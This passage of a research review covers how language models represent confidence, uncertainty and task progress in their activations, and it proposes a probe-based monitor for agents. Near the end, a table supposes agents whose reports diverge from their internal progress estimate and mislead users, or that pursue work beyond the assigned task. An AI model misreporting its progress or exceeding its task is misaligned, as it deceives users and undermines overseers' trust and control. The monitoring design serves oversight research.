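|---|---|---|
| Spread of the next-token distribution | Entropy of the output probabilities | It shows where a small change could send the model down another path |
| Probability that an answer is correct | Share of correct answers when the model answers the same question many times | It tells people which answers to check before acting on them |
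| Stated confidence | Ask the model | It is often the only signal a user sees, so errors in it mislead people directly |

Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of token i. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens have half each.

### A variable with two ends

All three quantities run between two ends, such as complete doubt and complete certainty, and don't loop back as the months of the year do. A curve that represents one of them therefore has no hole, so persistent cohomology can't detect it, as with years and character counts. The curve can shrink along its own length to a single point without tearing, so it has the same counts as a point. Adding a second such variable turns the curve into a sheet, and the counts stay the same.

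Persistent cohomology can even detect a loop in an open curve. If the curve follows 300° of a circle of radius 1, its ends are only 1 apart, and densely sampled points give a loop bar from 1 to 1.73. Comparing the two ends in the full activation space, as for an arch, helps reveal the error.

Curve fitting still works for confidence, with one centroid for each confidence level and length along the curve as the coordinate. Labels are needed to identify which end of the curve means certainty and to convert length into probability, because the halfway point needn't mean 50%. Steering along the curve then tests whether the model uses this coordinate.

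### Curves for a mean and a spread

*The Shape of Beliefs* (February 2026) applies this approach to the spread of a model's predictions. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, each a single token for this model. They drew the numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a chosen mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve. A hundred numbers are too few to show that shape clearly, so the model seems to be biased towards bell curves.

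The researchers recorded the residual stream at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and fixed the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve. When they varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 and fixed the mean at 500, the activations formed another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families had similar curves.

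The entropy of a normal distribution is the logarithm of its standard deviation plus a constant, so raising the standard deviation from 20 to 200 adds about 3.3 bits. The second curve is therefore ordered by next-token entropy. It does not necessarily track the model's uncertainty about the distribution, because a model can have high confidence that the numbers in its input are widely scattered.

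The model did become less certain when the distribution of the numbers changed. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the researchers switched to a mean of 700 and kept the standard deviation the same. The mean of the model's predictions soon reached 700, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations followed a matching path from one region to another. The paper calls these regions attractors, but the numbers in the prompt drive the movement, so the movement is not evidence that the activations would return to a region after a disturbance.

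An observer who assumed that the source never changes would adapt much more slowly. After 300 numbers from the new source, they would average all 1,300 and predict a mean of 392 with a standard deviation of 196. Llama evidently gives recent numbers more weight. When the source kept switching back and forth, the model also adapted faster to later switches than to earlier ones.

The switch shows that entropy alone isn't enough to tell why a model's predictions have widened. The source may be noisy, or the context may contain conflicting evidence about which source produced it.

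### Steering the mean without changing the spread

The researchers then tried to move the model's mean prediction from 300 to 500 by changing the activations in the last layer. Moving the activations in a straight line towards the centroid for 700 shifted the mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving them along a curve through the centroids kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. Steering a model's estimate in a straight line, ignoring the curvature, may therefore also change how certain its predictions are. The experiment doesn't show that earlier layers calculate with the curve, because changes to the last layer act almost directly on the output.

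The two curves also don't simply add together. When the researchers added the shift for a new mean from one curve to the shift for a new standard deviation from the other, the result did not match the real centroids for most combinations. A standard deviation curve fitted at one mean may therefore be wrong at another.

### Linear field probes

A linear field probe is a family of linear probes, one for each value of a variable, with directions that change smoothly as the value changes. The reading for value μ is

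f(x, μ) = x · w(μ)

where x is the activation and w(μ) is the probe's direction for that value. On the four-cell ring, the reading for heading p could be cos p times the difference between cells A and C, plus sin p times the difference between B and D. This equals 40 cos(θ − p), which is largest when p is the true heading θ.

For the number lists, the researchers trained a classifier to choose among nine means from 300 to 700. It was right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. A classifier might do as well on categories with no order, so the evidence for a continuous variable comes from the probe directions. Neighbouring means had similar directions, and the researchers could estimate the direction for 350 from those for 300 and 400. A probe trained to separate two neighbouring means also became less accurate on pairs further along the range, as one would expect if the direction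 rotates along the range.

The probe directions form their own curve, which can differ in shape from the curve of activations. The activations can curve through many dimensions while the probe directions change only a little. Steering with a smoothly changing probe direction also preserved the spread better than steering with a fixed one, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

An independent reproduction in 2026 confirmed most of these findings, including the two curves, the response to the switch and the advantage of curved steering. It also found that adding the two shifts works near the middle of the range but fails towards the corners. Even with the original code, the interpolated probe directions matched the trained ones much less closely than reported.

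The reproduction also weakens the original analysis's claim that the probe directions spread over more dimensions from layer to layer, then over fewer at the last. Training the same probes with the L-BFGS optimiser instead of AdamW gave few dimensions at every layer and removed the drop at the last layer. Rescaling the activations before training brought part of the drop back. The drop is therefore at least partly a result of how the probes were trained.

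### Entropy in ordinary prompts

Lists of numbers are an unusually clean case. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for an ordering by entropy in more varied text by applying PCA to the value vectors of the last layer's attention heads. In three models, the correlation between the first component and next-token entropy ranged in absolute value from 0.14 to 0.59, in most cases too weak for a reliable readout.

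The ordering was clearer on a constructed task, in which the prompt labelled up to eight words as positive or negative and then gave a new word. Agarwal and colleagues could calculate how uncertain an ideal observer would be after each set of examples. The first component correlated with that uncertainty at about 0.65 to 0.80 in four models, but at only 0.03 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses a compressed form of attention.

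Removing this component from Pythia-410M eliminated the ordering by uncertainty, but did not make the model's predictions correspondingly worse. Uncertainty can be read from this component, but the model probably also represents it elsewhere.

### Predicting which answers are correct

A signal of correctness can rank answers well, give accurate probabilities, or do both. AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are correct, the gap is 30 points, and the usual score averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. Rescaling a signal can fix its calibration without improving its ranking.

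Several 2026 papers report AUROC for very different questions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues) used trivia. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* included questions about plausible but invented things, such as a fictitious medical syndrome. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* probed activations just before the model chose an answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

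| Signal | Test | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 0.71 | Kumaran and colleagues |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 0.75 | Kumaran and colleagues |
| Stated confidence | Four model families, real and invented topics | 0.28 to 0.36 | *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* |
| Entropy at each token | Pooled results, real and invented topics | 0.76 | *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* |
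| Linear probe before the answer | Gemma 3 27B, several options | 0.59 | *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* |
| Linear probe after a supplied answer | 11 models, TruthfulQA | 0.80 to 0.97 | Cho and colleagues |
| Linear probe trained only on TruthfulQA | Eight models, three other question sets | 0.39 to 0.66 | Cho and colleagues |

The results for stated confidence conflict, probably because the studies used different questions. An AUROC of 0.28 means that the models were usually more confident when they were wrong. They were most confident on the plausible inventions, and trivia contains fewer questions of that kind. Cho and colleagues also found that results depended on the question set. On TruthfulQA, signals based on the output scored between 0.44 and 0.64 in the four models compared, far below the probes. On three ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2-7B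 whether an answer was true worked about as well as reading its activations. Internal signals therefore seem most useful when a model confidently repeats a misconception.

The high TruthfulQA scores measure how well a probe distinguishes right answers from wrong ones when the researchers supply both, not how well it would judge what a model writes itself. The probe that read Gemma's activations before the model had chosen an answer did little better than chance.

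The larger problem is that a probe that works on one kind of question could give false reassurance on another. Each question set had a readable direction for correctness, but the directions differed between sets. The directions for TruthfulQA and for HaluEval, a set of hallucinated answers, were almost perpendicular, and probes trained on TruthfulQA ranked HaluEval's answers worse than chance. Training on several sets at once raised the average score on sets left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models, but barely helped the smallest GPT-2 model.

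### What a model can predict and what it states

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained a linear probe on graded labels instead of right-or-wrong ones. They had models answer each question 50 times, and the probe predicted the share of correct answers from the activation at the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share. Some of this correlation may reflect how hard the questions were, since the model had not yet written anything.

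Another probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. This alone is weak evidence that the quantities are separate. If two coordinates always have the same value, two probes that each read a different one will be perpendicular but give identical readings. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared ten-dimensional subspaces for the two quantities, and found them almost as far apart as random subspaces.

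For each question, they then steered the model's stated confidence towards the probe's estimate of accuracy. This greatly reduced the calibration error on mathematics questions.

| Model | Stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

Unlike the TruthfulQA probes, a steering direction for stated confidence transferred to new tasks. Using a direction from mathematics questions, Miao and Ungar moved Llama's average stated confidence on trivia from 6% to 77% across a range of steering strengths. The same range moved Qwen's only from 53% to 64%.

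These smooth shifts are in averages, so they don't show that stated confidence is continuous. An average of 50% could come from a model that says 0% half the time and 100% the other half. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that, in the models and task it studied, stated confidence works as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible. Small instruction-tuned models can also report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, according to earlier work cited in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). In such cases, the replies may form one or two clusters instead of the curve an analyst expects. Plotting individual replies would show whether they do.

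Kumaran and colleagues provide the best evidence about how a model uses an internal confidence signal. Gemma 3 27B gathers information from the answer's tokens and stores it at the line break after the answer, before it reaches any request for a rating. Copying the activation at that line break from a low-confidence example into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence examples served as a control. The stored signal also contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while a probe at the line break explained 38%.

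Probes could also decode confidence at the next token, but steering there had no effect. So finding a confidence curve at a token would not show that the model uses it there.

A probe can also reveal influences that a model's written reasoning leaves out. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from a model that forecasts world events. The probes were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. When the researchers removed a news article from the prompt, changes in the probe's reading had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast, compared with 0.22 for changes in the written reasoning. The probes also predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases.

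### Whether a curved readout does better

So far there is little sign that methods that can follow curved boundaries predict correctness better than a linear probe. Cho and colleagues compared several such methods with a linear probe, using the eight dimensions most related to correctness. Measuring the distance to the centroids of correct and incorrect answers worked about as well as the linear probe. A method based on the outer boundary of each group scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower in models from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B. Splitting each group into two or three clusters also made the results slightly worse.

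This is good evidence that a straight boundary can separate right answers from wrong ones. It is weaker evidence about graded confidence, because labels with two values give only two centroids, and a line always passes through two points. A good linear fit also doesn't rule out a curve, as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed.

A fairer comparison would use labels like those of Miao and Ungar. Researchers could sort questions into ten groups by the share of correct answers, fit a curve through the centroids of nine groups and check where the tenth falls. They could then compare the length coordinate with a linear probe on a new set of questions. If the linear probe predicts accuracy equally well, the curve would still be useful for steering, where it had its clearest advantage on the number lists.

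### Confidence as size instead of position

Confidence may also change the size of another variable's manifold, as running speed does in grid cells. Ye and Wessel (2025), in *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry*, reanalysed the recordings of Gardner and colleagues by fitting a smooth manifold to the rat's location and running speed together. At any fixed speed, the neural states formed a torus-like shape, which grew as the rat ran faster.

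The noise grew too, but nearby locations still became easier to tell apart. For example, if a ring has a radius of 1 and noise of 0.3 along it, the typical error in the angle is about 17°. If the radius then grows by 50% and the noise by 20%, the error falls to about 14°.

A persistent homology barcode would not reveal the speed, so an analyst could recover both circular coordinates perfectly and still overlook it. The tori for different speeds nest inside one another, and together they have the same holes as a single torus. Speed varies along a line with two ends, so it adds no holes for the barcode to count.

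Similarly, sentences that left the weekday uncertain moved Llama's activations towards the centre of the weekday ring. Researchers looking for this kind of confidence should measure each activation's distance from the centre as well as its angle, before any step that rescales the vectors to the same length. They should use individual activations because averaging scattered points also pulls a centroid inwards.

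The distance could represent something other than confidence, such as how strongly the text mentions weekdays at all. Researchers could check whether the distance predicts errors on new questions, then change it without changing the angle. If the distance represents confidence, the model should keep the same answer but state it with more or less certainty.

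## Tracking progress towards a goal

A model's confidence that it will finish a task can be high when it has barely begun, so progress must be measured separately. Cells in the frontal cortex of mice track progress towards a goal directly. The signals that researchers have found in language models mostly track related quantities, such as how much text remains.

### Goal-progress cells

In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained 13 mice in a maze with a 3 × 3 grid of platforms. Four platforms gave water, but only in the repeating order a, b, c, d. The reward locations changed with each new task, but the loop of four stayed the same. Experienced mice often took the shortest route from d back to a on the first lap of a new task, so they had learned the loop as well as the individual routes.

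The researchers then recorded cells in the medial frontal cortex of seven mice. They defined goal progress as the fraction of the time between two rewards that had passed. The last third of a 9-second trip begins at second 6, and the last third of a 15-second trip begins at second 10. A cell tuned to late progress therefore fires later on the longer trip, while a cell tuned to elapsed time fires at the same second on both.

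The researchers predicted each neuron's firing from its average activity at five levels of progress and at each of the nine platforms. They tested each prediction on a leg of a task that they had left out of the averages. The regression also included speed, acceleration, time since the last reward and distance from it as competing explanations. Of 1,252 neurons, 74% were consistently tuned to progress. The controls rule out firing that simply rises or falls with time or distance, but not every possible dependence on them.

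Some cells also preferred one leg of the loop, such as the trip from b to c. This preference usually changed from task to task, while the preferred level of progress stayed the same. El-Gaby and colleagues found no explicit code for progress around the whole loop. In UMAP plots of single tasks, the activity formed a flower shape with four petals, one for each leg, or five when the loop had five rewards.

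The progress signal in these cells therefore resets at every reward. A similar signal in a language model could be at 0.9 because the model has almost finished one file, even though most of the job remains.

### A progress variable found without labels

Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, found a related variable without deciding beforehand what to look for. Their mice ran back and forth on a straight track with water at both ends, while head-mounted microscopes imaged neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the medial frontal cortex. The researchers used nonlinear dimensionality reduction to sort the population states into clusters, and compared the clusters with the animals' behaviour only afterwards. The clusters matched drinking, turning, rearing, and starting and ending a run.

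Within the two running clusters, the states had an intrinsic dimension of about 1 and no holes, so they formed a line. Position on this line tracked the mouse's distance from the end where it had started, in both running directions. Rubin and colleagues called this variable the trajectory phase. It explained 67% of the variance in the activity, compared with 48% for elapsed time and 40% for speed and acceleration together. In all three mice, a decoder trained on runs in one direction also worked in the other. This transfer failed in the hippocampus, where the code for position differs between the two directions.

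On a track of fixed length, however, the distance covered and the share of the run completed always rise together. The maze task gives better evidence of progress tracking because its goals were different distances apart.

### Progress through a reasoning trace

The closest work on language models is *Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025). It studied two reasoning models, versions of Qwen (32 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion) trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Such models write a long trace of working before they answer. The researchers labelled each token with its relative position in the trace, j/N for token j of N, and trained a linear regression to predict this label from the last layer's activation. A small nonlinear network did no better than the regression, but a recurrent network that read the activations in order did, even on a set of mathematics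 problems it had not trained on.

The probe's reading often fell when the model began to check its answer by another method. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" tended to lower it, while "right" and "so" raised it. The probe therefore tracks more than the number of tokens so far. But Eisenstadt and colleagues report no baseline that uses only token position, so it is unclear how much of the probe's accuracy comes from position alone.

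Adding the probe's direction to the last layer's activations made the traces shorter. The table gives the number of correct answers from the Qwen model on 420 competition problems, with a limit on output tokens.

| Token limit | Unchanged | Steered | Asked to be concise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 36 | 100 | 53 | 148 |
| 1,024 | 154 | 201 | 211 | 256 |
| 2,048 | 278 | 284 | 316 | 300 |

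Most of the benefit seems to come from finishing before the token limit, since it nearly disappears when the limit is 2,048 tokens. At that limit, steering reduced the Llama model's correct answers from 112 to 102. Steering acts on the last layer, so it may just make decisive words, or the marker that ends the trace, more likely without changing any estimate the model uses earlier in its calculation.

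Position in a trace is also a flawed label, because it does not measure progress on the problem. *AlphaOne* (2025) separates the two and calls exact progress intractable to measure. *DyCon* (2026) reports that reasoning models typically reach the correct answer well before their traces end. A LessWrong post, *the termination circuit*, reports that for most of the school mathematics problems a small Qwen model solves, the answer is settled about halfway through the trace. At that point, a perfect position probe would output 0.5 for a problem the model had already solved.

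### Remaining length

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens of an answer remain. They compared the main probe, which reads a new activation at every token, with a baseline that estimates the total length from the activation at the end of the prompt and then subtracts one for each token. If the main probe is more accurate than the baseline, the later activations contain information that the first estimate lacked.

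| Questions given to Llama 3.1 8B | Average error of a constant guess (tokens) | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| Competition mathematics | 151 | 123 | 110 |
| Multiple-choice exams | 172 | 123 | 124 |
| Long reasoning problems | 188 | 129 | 131 |
| Trivia | 61 | 61 | 50 |

Across three models and up to seven datasets, the probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 comparisons. This is good evidence that activations often contain an estimate that changes as the model writes, although the probe's advantage is usually modest.

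A model can calculate the space left in a line from the text, but the remaining length of an answer is less definite. When Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each school mathematics question ten times, an answer's length typically differed by about 35 tokens from the median length of the other nine answers to the same question.

In Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", while it fell by about one token at comparable positions. The experiment doesn't show whether the model represents that it now has more work to do or the probe learned to respond to that word. Moving Llama's layer 24 activations along the probe's direction changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. The researchers did not try random directions for comparison or measure accuracy, and they say their results don't show that the model uses the estimate.

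Engineers want to forecast the length of a model's answer so they can schedule work on their computers. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) makes these forecasts from the model's activations, and *OUTLETS* (2026) explains that updating a forecast as the model writes lets a scheduler react when an answer runs long. The number of tokens left is the right quantity for scheduling, but it doesn't measure progress, because an answer with 50 tokens left is half finished if its total length is 100 tokens and 95% finished if it is 1,000.

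### Step numbers and expected success

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, asked three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to number their reasoning steps. Linear classifiers trained on the activation just before each step could identify the step's number, usually with over 90% accuracy in the best layers. Classifiers trained on school mathematics were at least 85% accurate on harder mathematics and on general exam questions.

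Sun and colleagues interpret this as tracking progress through the reasoning. But their labels count elapsed steps, so the third step gets the same label whether the reasoning has three steps or nine. Their separate classifier for the moment before the final answer is closer to a signal of completion.

Other work predicts whether an agent (a model that acts in repeated rounds with tools) will succeed. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes predicted failure in a text-based crafting game with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 after one round. In a simulated online shop, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) report in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* that activations recorded during programming and database tasks predict success better than signals from the output.

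Such scores may mostly reflect which tasks are hard. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, although it can't distinguish between successful and failed runs of the same task.

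When the researchers compared only runs of the same task by the same model, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run, and probes on hidden activations were also weak at that stage. In one collection of coding runs, a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour improved from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, so evidence about a particular run builds up over time.

*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains a separate success probe for each time step. This holds the number of elapsed steps constant but doesn't produce one coordinate for the whole run. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) may be closer to measuring progress, because it decodes properties of the program and edits that the agent has not yet made, and the edits still needed are part of the remaining work.

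Weak evidence also suggests that nonlinear methods could help. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted success from activations recorded before the model began to write. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a nonlinear one scored 0.76. However, the nonlinear probes deteriorated more than the linear ones when predicting the exact success rate.

### A design that separates progress from position

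A probe for progress could look accurate even if it decodes only the step number, because progress rises with the number of steps taken in most tasks. Suppose one task takes 12 steps and another takes 24. At step 6, progress is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second, but over all 36 steps, the step number has a correlation of 0.86 with progress.

A better experiment would give an agent tasks in which the number of steps taken doesn't determine progress. For example, the agent could convert one file per step, with progress defined as the share of the required files it has converted.

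| Situation | Steps taken | Files converted | Files required | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short job | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Long job | 6 | 6 | 24 | 0.25 |
| Long job, later | 12 | 12 | 24 | 0.5 |
| Stall: the next four conversions of the short job fail | 10 | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Setback: the seventh step of the short job deletes three converted files | 7 | 3 | 12 | 0.25 |
| New goal: the user adds 12 files to the short job | 6 | 6 | 24 | 0.25 |

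A step counter would give the same reading for the short job, the long job and the new goal. A progress coordinate should have the same value in the short job, the stall and the later point in the long job. The number of files left can't explain that match, because it is 6 in the short job and 12 in the long one. The new goal is especially useful because progress halves at once while the rest of the context hardly changes. Slow drift in the activations can produce smooth curves by itself, but it would not cause such a drop.

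To fit the coordinate, researchers could average the activations at each level of progress, using data balanced across steps taken and job lengths, and draw a curve through the centroids. Progress has two ends and does not form a loop, so persistent cohomology would not detect it. They could fit the curve on jobs of 12 and 24 files and test it on jobs of 18 files, then on a different kind of task. The files should vary in length so that token position varies too.

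The coordinate should also predict progress better than a baseline that uses only the transcript. If the transcript contains "6 of 12 files done", almost any probe will recover progress. Sorting the files into folders would also test for the resetting that El-Gaby and colleagues found. With three folders of four files, an agent that has finished the first folder has completed one subgoal but only a third of the job.

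Researchers should take readings after fixed numbers of steps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that the halfway point of a run depends on its final length, which nobody knows while the agent is still working.

Finally, an intervention could test whether the agent uses the coordinate. If it does, moving an early-layer activation along it from 0.25 to 1 should make the agent stop or report that it has finished, while an equally large move in a random direction should not.

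None of the language-model studies above uses this full design. Merzouk and colleagues use a countdown that controls for position, but their target is the length of the text rather than the amount of work done.

### When represented and actual progress differ

An overseer could compare the coordinate with what the agent reports and with an outside measure of progress, such as the number of files that pass a check.

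| Coordinate | Actual progress | Agent's report | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | The agent has missed some failed steps and may stop too early |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | The agent is repeating finished work, or pursuing something beyond the assigned task |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | The agent's report doesn't match its internal estimate and may mislead the user |

The same gaps could come from a bad probe. To check this in the first case, the overseer could tell the agent which steps failed. If the coordinate then falls to about 0.4, missing information probably caused the gap. If it stays at 0.9, the probe may be measuring something else, such as the number of steps.

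This comparison requires fitting the coordinate on runs where the agent has accurate information about its progress, then applying it to runs where the agent may not. Training a probe to match actual progress in every run, including those where the agent is mistaken, would obscure the gap between actual progress and the agent's estimate. None of the studies above measures this gap in an agent.

### What a usable monitor would need

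The coordinate would have to mean the same thing in different tasks. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes to predict remaining length. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat a constant guess in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets, but those trained on simple counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. A monitor fitted only to the file-conversion jobs might also fail on other tasks, so those jobs are better for testing a coordinate than for training one for general use.

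A method for tracking progress would also have to keep working when the model changes. Step-number classifiers transferred between the three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Sun and colleagues studied, with accuracy above 90% for nearly all pairs. But all three versions come from the same base model, and a model trained from scratch would arrange its activations along different directions.

The same problem arises with brains. Rubin and colleagues matched the shapes of two animals' point clouds, which let them decode one mouse's position or heading from the link between activity and behaviour in another. They did not try this with trajectory phase. An easier option for a developer is to rerun a standard set of tasks on every new version, refit the curve and measure its errors again.

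The error rate matters most for rare problems. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs stall, and a monitor catches 90% of the stalls but also flags 5% of the normal runs. It will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the alarms, since they can quickly dismiss a false one, but automatically stopping a good run wastes the work. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping runs early helped only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Developers would also need to measure the error separately for each kind of task.

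A linear probe gives a number for any activation, including one from a situation unlike anything in its training data. The monitor therefore needs a way to detect unfamiliar activations. It could measure each activation's distance from the fitted curve and flag distances larger than 99% of those on ordinary test runs. An ordinary run with 200 readings would still produce about two false flags, so the monitor should issue a warning only after several in a row. It should also check the part of the activation outside the small subspace containing the curve, because an unfamiliar activation can land on the curve when projected into that subspace.

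The progress and length studies above don't test such a warning, but one of them shows why it would be needed. Merzouk and colleagues trained and tested their probes only on answers that ended within 1,024 tokens, which excluded 31% to 38% of Llama's answers to the long reasoning problems. A monitor fitted this way has no examples of runs that go on too long, which are among the runs an overseer most needs to catch.
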